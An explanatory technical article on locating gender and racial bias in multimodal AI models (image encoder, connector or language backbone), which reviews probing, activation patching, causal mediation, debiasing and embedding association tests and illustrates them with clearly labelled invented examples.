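# Where biased associations arise in multimodal AI models: image encoder, connector or language model

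## What are the parts of a multimodal model, and what is a biased association?

A multimodal model is a neural network, or several joined together, that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. People use these models to search photo collections, write captions and answer questions about pictures. The models learn from huge collections of images with accompanying text, and they learn regularities about people as well as the names of things. Some of these regularities are biased associations, which are systematic links between a demographic group and an occupation, object or trait that the input does not warrant. For example, a model has a biased association if it labels female doctors as nurses far more often than it does male doctors in similar photographs. Most multimodal models join parts that developers trained separately, on different data and for different purposes,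 so a biased association can arise in more than one part.

Research on biased associations in multimodal models covers two designs. A dual encoder has one network for images and one for text, and compares their outputs. A large multimodal model (LMM), which many papers call a VLM or LVLM, feeds an encoded image into a language model, which then writes text. Both designs can process the same photograph, such as one of a doctor, a woman in scrubs with a stethoscope around her neck.

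### The photograph in a dual encoder

The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, from the company OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Both vectors therefore lie in one shared space, where the cosine of the angle between them measures how alike they are:

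$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Training is contrastive. A batch of N pairs gives N image vectors and N text vectors, so there are N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones, so that each image can be matched to its own caption within the batch, and each caption to its own image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. SigLIP, a later encoder from Google, scores every pairing separately with a sigmoid function. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), this makes training more stable and removes the dependence on batch size. CLIP's and SigLIP's image networks are both contrastive image encoders. Their training objective does not separate what a word means from what tends to appear beside it,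 because any visible feature that helps to find the right caption lowers the loss.

To classify the photograph, a user writes one short text per candidate label, such as "A photo of a doctor" and "A photo of a nurse". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image vector *v* and each text vector *t*, multiplies it by a learned scale *s*, and converts the results into probabilities:

$$p(k)=\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(v,t_j)}}$$

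The scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to the doctor text and 0.29 to the nurse text. At a scale of 100 and with only these two labels, "nurse" gets a probability of about 88%. A slight change in the image vector's direction can therefore change the label. The similarities also depend on the text vectors, so in a dual encoder either the image encoder or the text encoder can contribute to a wrong label.

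Attempts to trace an association to a single unit depend on the internal structure of the image encoder. ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that researchers use most, divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector, and another vector, the class token, gathers information about the whole picture. These 257 vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions in parallel, for example from the patch with the stethoscope to the class token. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. The heads and blocks add their results to the vectors they receive, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

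Each part of CLIP's image encoder adds its output to the stream, so the final image vector can be split into the contributions of those parts. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) use this to compute what each of the encoder's 384 attention heads (24 layers of 16) adds to the vector that CLIP compares with "nurse".

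### The photograph in a large multimodal model

An LMM usually keeps the image encoder of a dual encoder and replaces the text encoder with a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple example that joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder to Vicuna, an openly available chat model.

The photograph of the doctor first goes through CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors from the last layers, where CLIP's own classifier uses the single summary vector. A bias score for CLIP as a classifier therefore describes a slightly different object from the one LLaVA receives. The patch vectors do not yet fit the language model, whose input consists of word vectors of a certain width. The part that makes them fit is the connector. In LLaVA it is a single matrix **W**, which the model applies to every patch vector in the same way:

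$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Here *Z* stands for the image encoder's output and *H* for the visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model can process like words. The visual tokens enter the same sequence as the user's question, such as "What is this person's job?" The language backbone, the pretrained language model inside the LMM, then uses the visual tokens, the question and any answer text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word. It writes "nurse" next if that word has the highest probability. This step depends on what the backbone learned about words as well as on the visual tokens, because there is no stored picture of a nurse or text vector to compare against.

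Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the connector, on 595,000 image-text pairs, then adjusted both the connector and the language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept CLIP's image encoder frozen throughout, so anything it encodes about the doctor comes from its training before LLaVA. Other developers do update the encoder, so in their models this information could also come from the later training.

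Connectors differ in how much they can change the patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, an MLP (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an LMM from Google, averages neighbouring patches to reduce 4,096 patch vectors to 256 before a linear projection. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar design that cuts the number of tokens by a factor of four and then applies an MLP.

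The Q-Former is a much larger connector than a linear projector and has far more capacity to learn associations, such as those about nurses. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built it in *BLIP-2* as a transformer of 188 million parameters between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. Its 32 learned query vectors draw information from the image features through attention. With ViT-L/14 as the image encoder, it converts each image from 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. The language model never receives details that the queries don't extract. Li and colleagues initialized the Q-Former with weights from the language model BERT and pretrained it on 129 million captioned images.

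*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former. The 32 vectors for a question about the doctor's job can therefore differ from those for a question about the colour of the wall. The visual information that reaches the language model already depends on the wording of the question, which makes it harder to separate an image side from a text side.

The InternVL and Qwen-VL families both adopted LLaVA's sequence of encoder, MLP and language model, according to *From Pixels to Words* (2026). This modular design is still the usual one, though developers have begun to move away from it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models use a pretrained image encoder, while Kimi K3's was trained from scratch together with the language model. Encoder-free models pass image patches almost directly into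 the backbone; *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling as recent examples.

Brown and colleagues also compared these recipes with the same total computing budget. Encoders trained jointly with the backbone did as well as pretrained ones, while encoder-free models did worse on questions about images. Separate contrastive pretraining is therefore convenient but not essential. In a model without it, no association can come from a contrastive encoder, so finding an association's origin means finding which layers and training data produced it. The studies that trace bias inside LMMs mostly use modular models, such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

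### Encoding, association and answer

Three statements about the doctor's photograph are easy to confuse: the model encodes that the person is a woman, it links women with nursing, and it answers "nurse".

Gender is an encoded attribute if someone can read it from the model's internal vectors, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those vectors. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) trained a probe on the visual tokens of people whose gender was clear, and it predicted the gender label with 97% accuracy at the fourth layer. Encoded gender can also appear in an LMM's answers. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), which covers 22 open models, every model family matched the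 human annotators' gender labels at least 95% of the time.

None of this is a fault in itself. A model needs the information to write an accurate caption such as "a woman with a stethoscope". *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) reports the view that some learned gender and race features are harmless and that models need them to perform well. It also reports the reply that nobody can guarantee that a bias in the internal vectors will stay there.

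How an association is measured depends on the kind of model. For a dual encoder, *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor and Dandekar, 2025) takes a phrase describing an occupation or activity, computes its mean cosine similarity to a set of male faces, and subtracts its mean similarity to a set of female faces. A negative score for a nursing phrase would mean that the encoders place it nearer, on average, to the female faces.

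An LMM offers no such single number, so *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases* reports the probability that a model answers "yes" to questions a photograph cannot settle, such as whether a person can work under pressure. It then compares the average for pictures of men with the average for pictures of women. All 22 models showed a significant difference on more than 65% of the personality traits. To avoid mistaking the effects of clothing and workplaces for those of gender, the researchers discarded pictures in which another model recognised a particular job. However, their score measures the combined effect of every part of the model, so it cannot be used to distinguish an association in the image encoder from one in the language backbone.

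Users see the model's answer, and testing that answer for bias requires photographs with reliable labels. Many studies take them from *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a set of 32,000 photographs of 50,000 people intended only for evaluation. Human annotators labelled people's perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone, and assigned them to 52 classes such as nurse or guitarist. Annotators could give one person two classes, for example when someone in scrubs might be a doctor or a nurse. Yasser and colleagues found that a version of CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors in FACET as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Because scrubs can mislead a classifier about anyone, the gap between the groups, rather than either rate alone, points to gender.

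A model's internal associations can be the opposite of its answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see, covering 15 occupations, and gave them to four LMMs. They compared the visual tokens at each layer with lists of male and female words. For babysitters, the tokens were more strongly associated with the female words. But when asked to guess the person's gender, the models chose "male" for 72 to 97% of the babysitter pictures. The internal score is a rough measure, since it correlated only moderately with a probe on the same kind of picture (r = 0.52), but the result is still a reason to measure associations and answers separately.

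The question of origin is where in the model "woman" starts to count as evidence for "nurse". The information that the doctor is a woman comes from the image encoder, since it is the only part of a modular LMM that receives the pixels. The encoder may already represent this photograph as similar to photographs of nurses. Or it may pass on "woman", "scrubs" and "stethoscope" accurately, and the language backbone may infer "nurse" from associations it learned from text. Both routes produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires an experiment on the model's internals.

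### Social bias and language bias

The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. Social bias, as Lee and colleagues define it, is disproportionate and unfair weight for or against a person or group. "Language bias" or "modality bias" means that a model answers from the text and neglects the image. For example, Liu and colleagues report in their LLaVA-1.5 paper that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data lacked such questions. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses "debiasing" to mean removing these text-driven tendencies, so a paper with that word in its abstract may not be about gender or race.

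A model that answers "yes" to "Is this person a nurse?" for every photograph has a severe language bias and no measurable gender gap. Language bias can also hide a gap, because if a model nearly always answers "yes", its answers for men and women can differ only slightly. The two kinds of bias overlap when the model's language bias is itself about gender. If a language backbone has learned from text that nurses are women, it can give a stereotyped answer while ignoring the photograph. Marin-Llobet and colleagues accounted for this by also asking the models their question about gender without an image, which measures what the text alone produces.

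### Why the location matters

Methods for reducing bias change particular components of a model. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases*, the fine-tuning and pruning methods all altered the language model's weights and left the image encoder unchanged. If the encoder links women with nursing, such methods can at best train the language model to ignore what it receives from the encoder. Changing only the encoder would not remove a link that the language model learned from text.

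A biased association in an image encoder matters more when many models reuse that encoder, because the association is available to all of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenVision* that the same CLIP encoder, the large version for 336 × 336 pixel images, was the default from LLaVA to much later models such as Eagle, even as the language models around it changed quickly. The Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 models in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* likewise share one SigLIP encoder. Repairing a shared encoder could in principle help every model that uses it, but developers fitted each connector and backbone to the old encoder's output and might have to train them again.

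## What would show that an association comes from one component?

A claim that the answer "nurse" originates in the image encoder can mean four things:

- Training put the association there. Learning from captions, for example, moved the encoder's vectors for women in scrubs towards its vectors for nurses.
- The association first becomes readable there. A classifier can detect it in the encoder's vectors at some layer, though not in the layers before.
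- The output is most sensitive to changes there. Overwriting the encoder's vectors changes the answer more than overwriting anything else.
- A repair works best there. Retraining the encoder narrows the gap between men and women the most, with the least damage to the model's other abilities.

These meanings can point to different components. Suppose the language backbone learned the association from text, and the encoder passes on only that the doctor is a woman. If a researcher replaces the encoder's output with its output for a male doctor, the answer still changes from "nurse" to "doctor", so a sensitivity test points to the encoder. The easiest repair might be in the connector, which a developer could train to pass on less information about gender.

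### Reading the internal vectors

A linear probe tests whether a label can be read from the vectors at one layer of a model. A researcher trains the probe on the vectors that labelled photographs produce at that layer, then tests it on new photographs. Repeating this at every layer shows where the label first becomes readable.

A probe that predicts gender shows that the vectors encode gender, not that they link women with nursing. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) blurs this difference. It tested whether demographic bias in image-generating models comes from the vision encoder by running a balanced set of faces through the encoder and probing the vectors for attributes such as gender. It concluded that the encoder was unlikely to be the source, partly because the encoder seemed to preserve these attributes faithfully. But an encoder can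 represent gender accurately and still place women in scrubs close to nurses. Testing for that requires a measure that involves the occupation.

A weak probe result is also ambiguous, as Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* They trained probes on six text models to detect gender, race, religion and age. They measured the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example from one group above a random example from the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. In the same models, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of 300 sentences contained a marker. With 100 sentences and even fewer markers, it can drop to 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance.

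Hai and Li derived a formula for the best possible AUC. Let α be the share of sentences with a marker, *s* the distance between the two groups' average vectors relative to the spread within each group, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha)=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

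The terms cover pairs in which both sentences have a marker, only one does, or neither does and the probe has to guess. If the groups are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1, and α = 0.3 gives 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Under the theory's assumptions, a more complex probe cannot do better, because the sentences themselves lack the information. With 300 sentences, about 5 to 6% need a marker before even a good probe can reliably detect anything. Below that, a null result shows only that the test was too weak. Hai and Li tested only text models, but photographs raise the same problem if helmets or turned backs hide many people's gender.

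Scanning many layers or heads increases the risk of false detections. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, a batch of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one false detection 83 to 95% of the time.

A probe that scores perfectly at every layer doesn't help to locate an association either. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the multimodal model Chameleon-7B distinguished two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, so its scores couldn't reveal that interventions had the largest effect at layer 5.

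Researchers can also read internal vectors by projecting them into text space, which requires no training. In an LMM, a method called the logit lens multiplies a vector from an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vectors into word scores, and the researcher looks at which words score highest. In CLIP, Yasser and colleagues do the equivalent by comparing one attention head's contribution with the text vector for "nurse". The result concerns the occupation itself, so it is closer to the association than a gender probe is.

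However, the logit lens assumes that intermediate vectors are already in the format of the final ones, which is least likely to be true in early layers. Projection also captures only what a component adds directly to the output. If one head passes on "woman" and a later head turns that into "nurse", only the later head gets a high score for "nurse".

### Changing the vectors and watching the answer

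To find out whether the model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to intervene. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the standard procedure, activation replacement, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Applied to the doctor, it would go like this:

1. Choose two photographs of doctors that differ only in the person's gender.
2. Run the model on the man's photograph and save the output of one component, such as an attention head.
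3. Run it on the woman's photograph, but overwrite that component's output with the saved values.
4. Measure how far the probability of "nurse" moves towards its value for the man.
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Putting the man's values into the woman's run shows whether her original values were necessary for "nurse", while putting the woman's values into the man's run shows whether they are sufficient to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two directions can give different results. Removing one of two heads has no effect if either is enough to produce "nurse", and inserting only one has no effect if the model needs both. Some language models also have backup heads, which become active when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one study they cite, backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

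Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many photographs. It also tests sensitivity, but less precisely, because it removes everything the component contributes about the photograph, including the stethoscope. If a researcher mean-ablated the encoder's entire output, the language model would receive the same image input for every photograph, and the gender gap would disappear no matter which component had learned the association.

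Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing and replacement in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a small vision transformer to count black shapes, then moved vectors between pictures with different counts. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Replacing the vectors for patches that contained shapes could change the answer in the middle layers, where a probe read the count from them poorly, but had no effect in the final layers, where the probe read it accurately. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong ones for both kinds of vector.

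This was a toy task, but language models show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many separate features and examined which ones a probe relied on. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

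Causal mediation analysis uses activation replacement to measure a component's effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced it to the study of bias in language models with *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which examined GPT-2, a text-only model from OpenAI. The method comes from research on cause and effect. In a typical example, a drug affects patients' health directly but also gives them headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin is called a mediator because the drug leads patients to take it and it then affects their health too. In a neural network, the mediator is a component.

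Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word:

$$y(u)=\frac{p(\text{he}\mid u)}{p(\text{she}\mid u)}$$

They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and measured the ratio again. Write *y*₀ for the ratio with the original prompt and *y*₁ for the ratio with the changed one. Write *z*(0) and *z*(1) for the values that the chosen component takes in those two runs. Averaged over many prompts *u*, the total effect (TE), direct effect (NDE) and indirect effect (NIE) are:

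$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_1}{y_0}-1\right]$$

$$\mathrm{NDE}=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{1,\,z(0)}}{y_0}-1\right]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{0,\,z(1)}}{y_0}-1\right]$$

For the direct effect, the prompt changes but the component keeps its value from the original prompt. For the indirect effect, the prompt stays the same and only the component changes, to the value it has under the new prompt. In one example, the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" was 3.1%/22.4%, or 0.14, after "The nurse said that" and 31.5%/2.4%, or 13.1, after "The man said that". The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

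The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if the component has the same influence under both prompts:

$$y_1-y_{1,\,z(0)}=y_{0,\,z(1)}-y_0$$

This was approximately true of GPT-2's attention heads. The sum of their separate indirect effects was within about 11% of their joint effect, and ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of all of them. But the separate effects of the same model's neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this difference may come from measuring effects as a ratio of probabilities, because contributions that add up in the model's internal scores multiply in that ratio.

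The location of the strongest effects also depended on the kind of component. The attention heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers, while the most influential neurons were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. Vig and colleagues measured heads and neurons on different sets of prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither identifies a single place where GPT-2's gender bias is located. An untrained copy of GPT-2 small had a total effect of only 0.12, which confirms that training produced the bias but doesn't show which component learned it.

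Mediation also reveals little about a whole component of an LMM if two runs differ only in the photograph. Every difference between the runs must pass through the encoder's output and then the connector, so each component's indirect effect equals the total effect by definition. A share of 100% for the encoder would show only that photographs enter the model there. The method is more informative for parts that information can bypass, such as single attention heads, or for inputs that enter separately. Researchers have since used it to compare the image and text sides of GLIP, an object-detection model, and to compare layers within LMMs.

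### A gap of 10 points

Even a well-designed experiment can mislead if it changes only one component at a time. Suppose a model answers "nurse" for 30% of female doctors and 20% of male doctors, a gap of 10 percentage points. A researcher can neutralise the encoder, so that it still encodes gender but no longer places women in scrubs closer to nurses. They can also neutralise the language model, so that it no longer infers "nurse" from "woman". The table gives invented results for two models.

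| Neutralised | Gap left in model A | Gap left in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Encoder only | 8 | 2 |
| Language model only | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In model A, repairing only the encoder removes 2 points of the 10-point gap and repairing only the language model removes 3, but repairing both removes all of it. The single repairs remove little because either component can produce most of the gap without the other. The encoder's association alone yields 7 points, and the language model's alone yields 8. Someone who added up the single-repair results might wrongly conclude that half of the gap comes from somewhere else, and a team that tested the repairs only separately might abandon both because each looks weak.

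In model B, repairing only the encoder removes 8 points of a 10-point gap, and repairing only the language model removes 7. The two effects add up to more than the whole gap because most of it arises only when both associations are present. Reporting that 80% of the bias comes from the encoder would be misleading, since by the same reasoning 70% comes from the language model.

The question of how much of the gap is due to the encoder therefore has two answers for each model. In model A, removing the encoder's association from the intact model reduces the gap by 2 points, but adding it to a neutral model creates a gap of 7 points. In model B, the figures are 8 and 3. Measuring all four combinations in the table shows this difference between the models much better than testing one component, which reveals very little.

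Some of the apparent interaction between components can come from measuring effects in percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same increase in a word's internal score, or logit, can raise its probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend measuring the difference between the logits of two answers, because the components' contributions to that difference are mostly additive.

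### Repairing, swapping or removing one part

Debiasing one part of a model while freezing the rest tests where a repair works best. *Freeze and Reveal* (Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues, 2025) retrained only CLIP's image encoder, only its text encoder, or both, on examples that contradict gender stereotypes. It then tested how accurately each version matched gender labels to people in workplace photographs. The study treated whichever encoder's retraining narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women more as the more biased one.

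On photographs of two people, the original gap in accuracy was 0.30. Retraining the text encoder reduced it to 0.17, retraining the image encoder to 0.08, and retraining both to 0.07. Retraining each encoder alone removed 0.13 and 0.22, which adds up to 0.35, but retraining both removed only 0.23. This is the same overlap as in model B, but in a real system. Retraining the image encoder clearly worked better than retraining the text encoder, but the figures can't be read as shares of the bias, and they don't show which encoder learned it.

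The size of the gap can also mislead when considered without accuracy. Another debiasing method subtracts a learned change from the weights. Applying it to the text encoder left a gap of just 0.08 between men and women, but mainly because the model was now wrong about nearly everyone. Its average accuracy had fallen from 56% to 6%.

The best place for a repair is not necessarily where the output is most sensitive. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, such as the location of a landmark. To measure sensitivity, they added noise to the subject's name in each fact and tested how well restoring the original values at each layer brought back the correct answer. They then rewrote the facts at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding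 the sensitivity results raised this only to 94.8%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a close match between sensitive layers and good editing layers in one model (ρ = 0.98) but a much weaker match in another (ρ = 0.33). Both papers concern facts, and biased associations may behave differently, but a sensitive layer is only a candidate for repair until someone has tried repairing other layers.

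Successfully reducing a bias can even make it easier to detect inside a model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied a shortcut in which models assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share the same words. One debiasing method raised accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails from 38.9% to 75.3%, but a probe's accuracy at detecting the word overlap inside the model also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%. Judged by the probe alone, the method would have seemed to make the bias worse.

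The claim that training put an association in a component is the hardest of the four to test, because the evidence lies in the training process. One approach is to freeze a component during training and see whether the bias still develops. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) froze the image encoder of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA. The model's general performance suffered, but its tendency to neglect the image developed almost exactly as it did without freezing, which is good evidence that this language bias does not depend on updating the encoder. The experiment did not cover social bias, though, and freezing an encoder can't rule out associations it learned earlier, in contrastive pretraining.

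Researchers can also test for the source of an association by swapping components. They build two LMMs that differ only in the encoder, train both in the same way and compare their gaps. If the larger gap follows one encoder across several language backbones, that encoder is probably the source. But a new encoder requires retraining the connector and often the backbone, so the swap never changes only the encoder. Comparing finished models gives even weaker evidence. For instance, *Language Bias in LVLMs* links Qwen2.5-VL's lower language bias than LLaVA-1.5 to its stronger image encoder, but the two models also differ in their language backbones and training data.

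The crudest variant removes the image altogether. *VIGNETTE* (2025) compared how often Llama-3.2 chose people of various nationalities with and without an image. The model chose British and other European identities more often with images, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani ones more often with text alone. The paper attributes this difference to the vision component. However, the language model also behaves differently when it receives visual tokens, so the difference could arise in any component that processes the image.

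### Photographs that differ in more than gender

All of these methods need a gap to trace, and gender may not fully explain that gap. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, a paper for the computer-vision conference ICCV 2025, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues trained classifiers to guess people's gender from their surroundings in four common sets of test photographs, including FACET. With the person blacked out, the classifiers were 58 to 66% accurate, where chance is 50%. Using a list of the objects in the picture, they were 71 to 81% accurate, although these lists could include clothing such as skirts, which may explain part of that figure.

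They then altered the photographs slightly, without hiding anyone's gender, and remeasured the bias scores. For LMMs, the score was the gap in "yes" answers between photographs of men and of women, much as in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases*. Slightly blurring the background changed this score by 166% for LLaVA-OneVision on one set of photographs. Masking 10% of the objects in FACET changed it by 41% for Qwen2-VL, and object masking moved that model from the least biased in the comparison to the second most biased. CLIP models were more stable, but the gender imbalance in their image search results still changed by up to 51%. Changing the brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the sets, usually had little effect.

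Hirota and colleagues conclude that current scores reflect models' responses to features such as backgrounds and objects rather than actual gender bias, which goes further than their results. They report the size of each change but not its direction, so some gaps may have grown, and a small gap can easily change by a large percentage. The experiment shows that the scores are fragile, but not how much of the original gap was due to backgrounds and objects.

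Activation replacement locates whatever differs between two photographs, which is a serious problem for tracing gender associations. If one photograph shows a female doctor on a hospital ward and the other a male doctor in an office, a component that seems to carry gender may instead carry information about the setting. Pairs of photographs that differ only in gender would avoid this, but real ones are rare, and Hirota and colleagues warn that image generators introduce biases of their own. A practical check is to blur the backgrounds, mask some objects and repeat the experiment to see whether the same component still stands out.

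## Are the associations already present in the image encoder, and how did it learn them?

Contrastive image encoders contain biased associations before anyone connects them to a language model. Researchers can measure these associations by comparing image vectors, for example by testing whether photographs of men lie closer to pictures of offices than photographs of women do. How the encoders learned them is harder to establish. CLIP learned from captioned photographs, so an association in its image vectors may come from the photographs, the captions, or both.

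### How embedding association tests work

The usual way to measure associations in an image encoder is an embedding association test, which adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the human test, people sort words or pictures into paired categories, and faster sorting suggests a stronger mental association. The embedding test uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times. Steed and Caliskan (2020) developed it for image vectors in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*.

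Their test uses four sets of pictures. *X* and *Y* show two groups, such as men and women, and *A* and *B* show two attributes, such as career and family. Every picture *w* of a person gets a score for how much closer it is to the career pictures than to the family pictures:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in units of the standard deviation of all the scores:

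$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two photographs of men have average similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 to the career pictures, and 0.26 and 0.27 to the family pictures. Their scores are the differences, 0.04 and 0.02. If two photographs of women score 0.01 and −0.01, the group averages are 0.03 and 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.021, and dividing the difference between the averages by it gives a *d* of about 1.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

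An effect size measures the gap between the groups relative to the spread of the scores, so if every score in the example were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.4. When the groups are of equal size, *d* cannot exceed 2, because a wider gap also increases the standard deviation.

To test whether a gap could be due to chance, Steed and Caliskan reassign the photographs to the two groups in every possible way. With four photographs, there are six possible assignments, and only the real one gives a gap this large. Chance would produce it one time in six, so even an effect size of 1.4 would not be statistically significant.

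A single-category version of the test scores one picture or word at a time, which allows researchers to compare individual photographs:

$$d(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\,\cos(w,x)}$$

With CLIP, the attributes can also be words, but the result then depends on the text encoder too. To measure the image encoder alone, a test must use only pictures.

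### Do associations predict what the model retrieves?

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores predict the results of image and text searches, using two sizes of CLIP (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) and BLIP-2.

Their portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains 597 standardized photographs of people who reported their own race and gender. The white background and fixed pose remove many of the differences in setting that affect ordinary photographs. The researchers kept only neutral expressions and used an image generator to blend pairs of faces within each group. They then drew 1,000 images for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women.

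The emotional images came from OASIS, a set of 900 pictures of animals, objects, people and scenes that 822 participants had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. The emotional text came from about 20,000 English words with similar ratings, placed in neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy".

In one experiment, each face got a single-category score based on the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words. The model then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to that face, and the researchers averaged the pleasantness ratings of their words. For each group, they computed Spearman's ρ between the scores and the averages, which equals 1 if both rank the faces in the same order.

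Other experiments used written labels such as "Black woman" to retrieve pictures, or searched with emotional material and counted how often each group appeared in the results. Two baselines tested whether pleasant items retrieve pleasant items and whether faces retrieve the right group labels.

| Starting material | Association tested | Mean ρ, image to text | Mean ρ, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|
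| Emotional pictures or words (baseline) | Pleasantness | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Faces or group labels (baseline) | Social group | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Faces or group labels | Pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Emotional pictures or words | Social group | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Across all 114 combinations of experiment, model and group, ρ averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Correlations were often higher with the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, than with the smaller ViT-B/32. For White women's faces, for example, ρ was 0.88 with the larger model and 0.78 with the smaller. Some of the lowest values came from BLIP-2 when it retrieved pictures for labels describing Asian men (0.51) and Black men (0.53).

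These correlations are less surprising than they look, because both measures come from the same cosine similarities. The 50 words used to score a face are also among the words the model can retrieve, and a face close to the most pleasant words will usually be close to other pleasant words too. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial, since it varies between groups. That is true, but the variation shows how consistently the model arranges pleasant and unpleasant content around each group, not how badly it treats the group.

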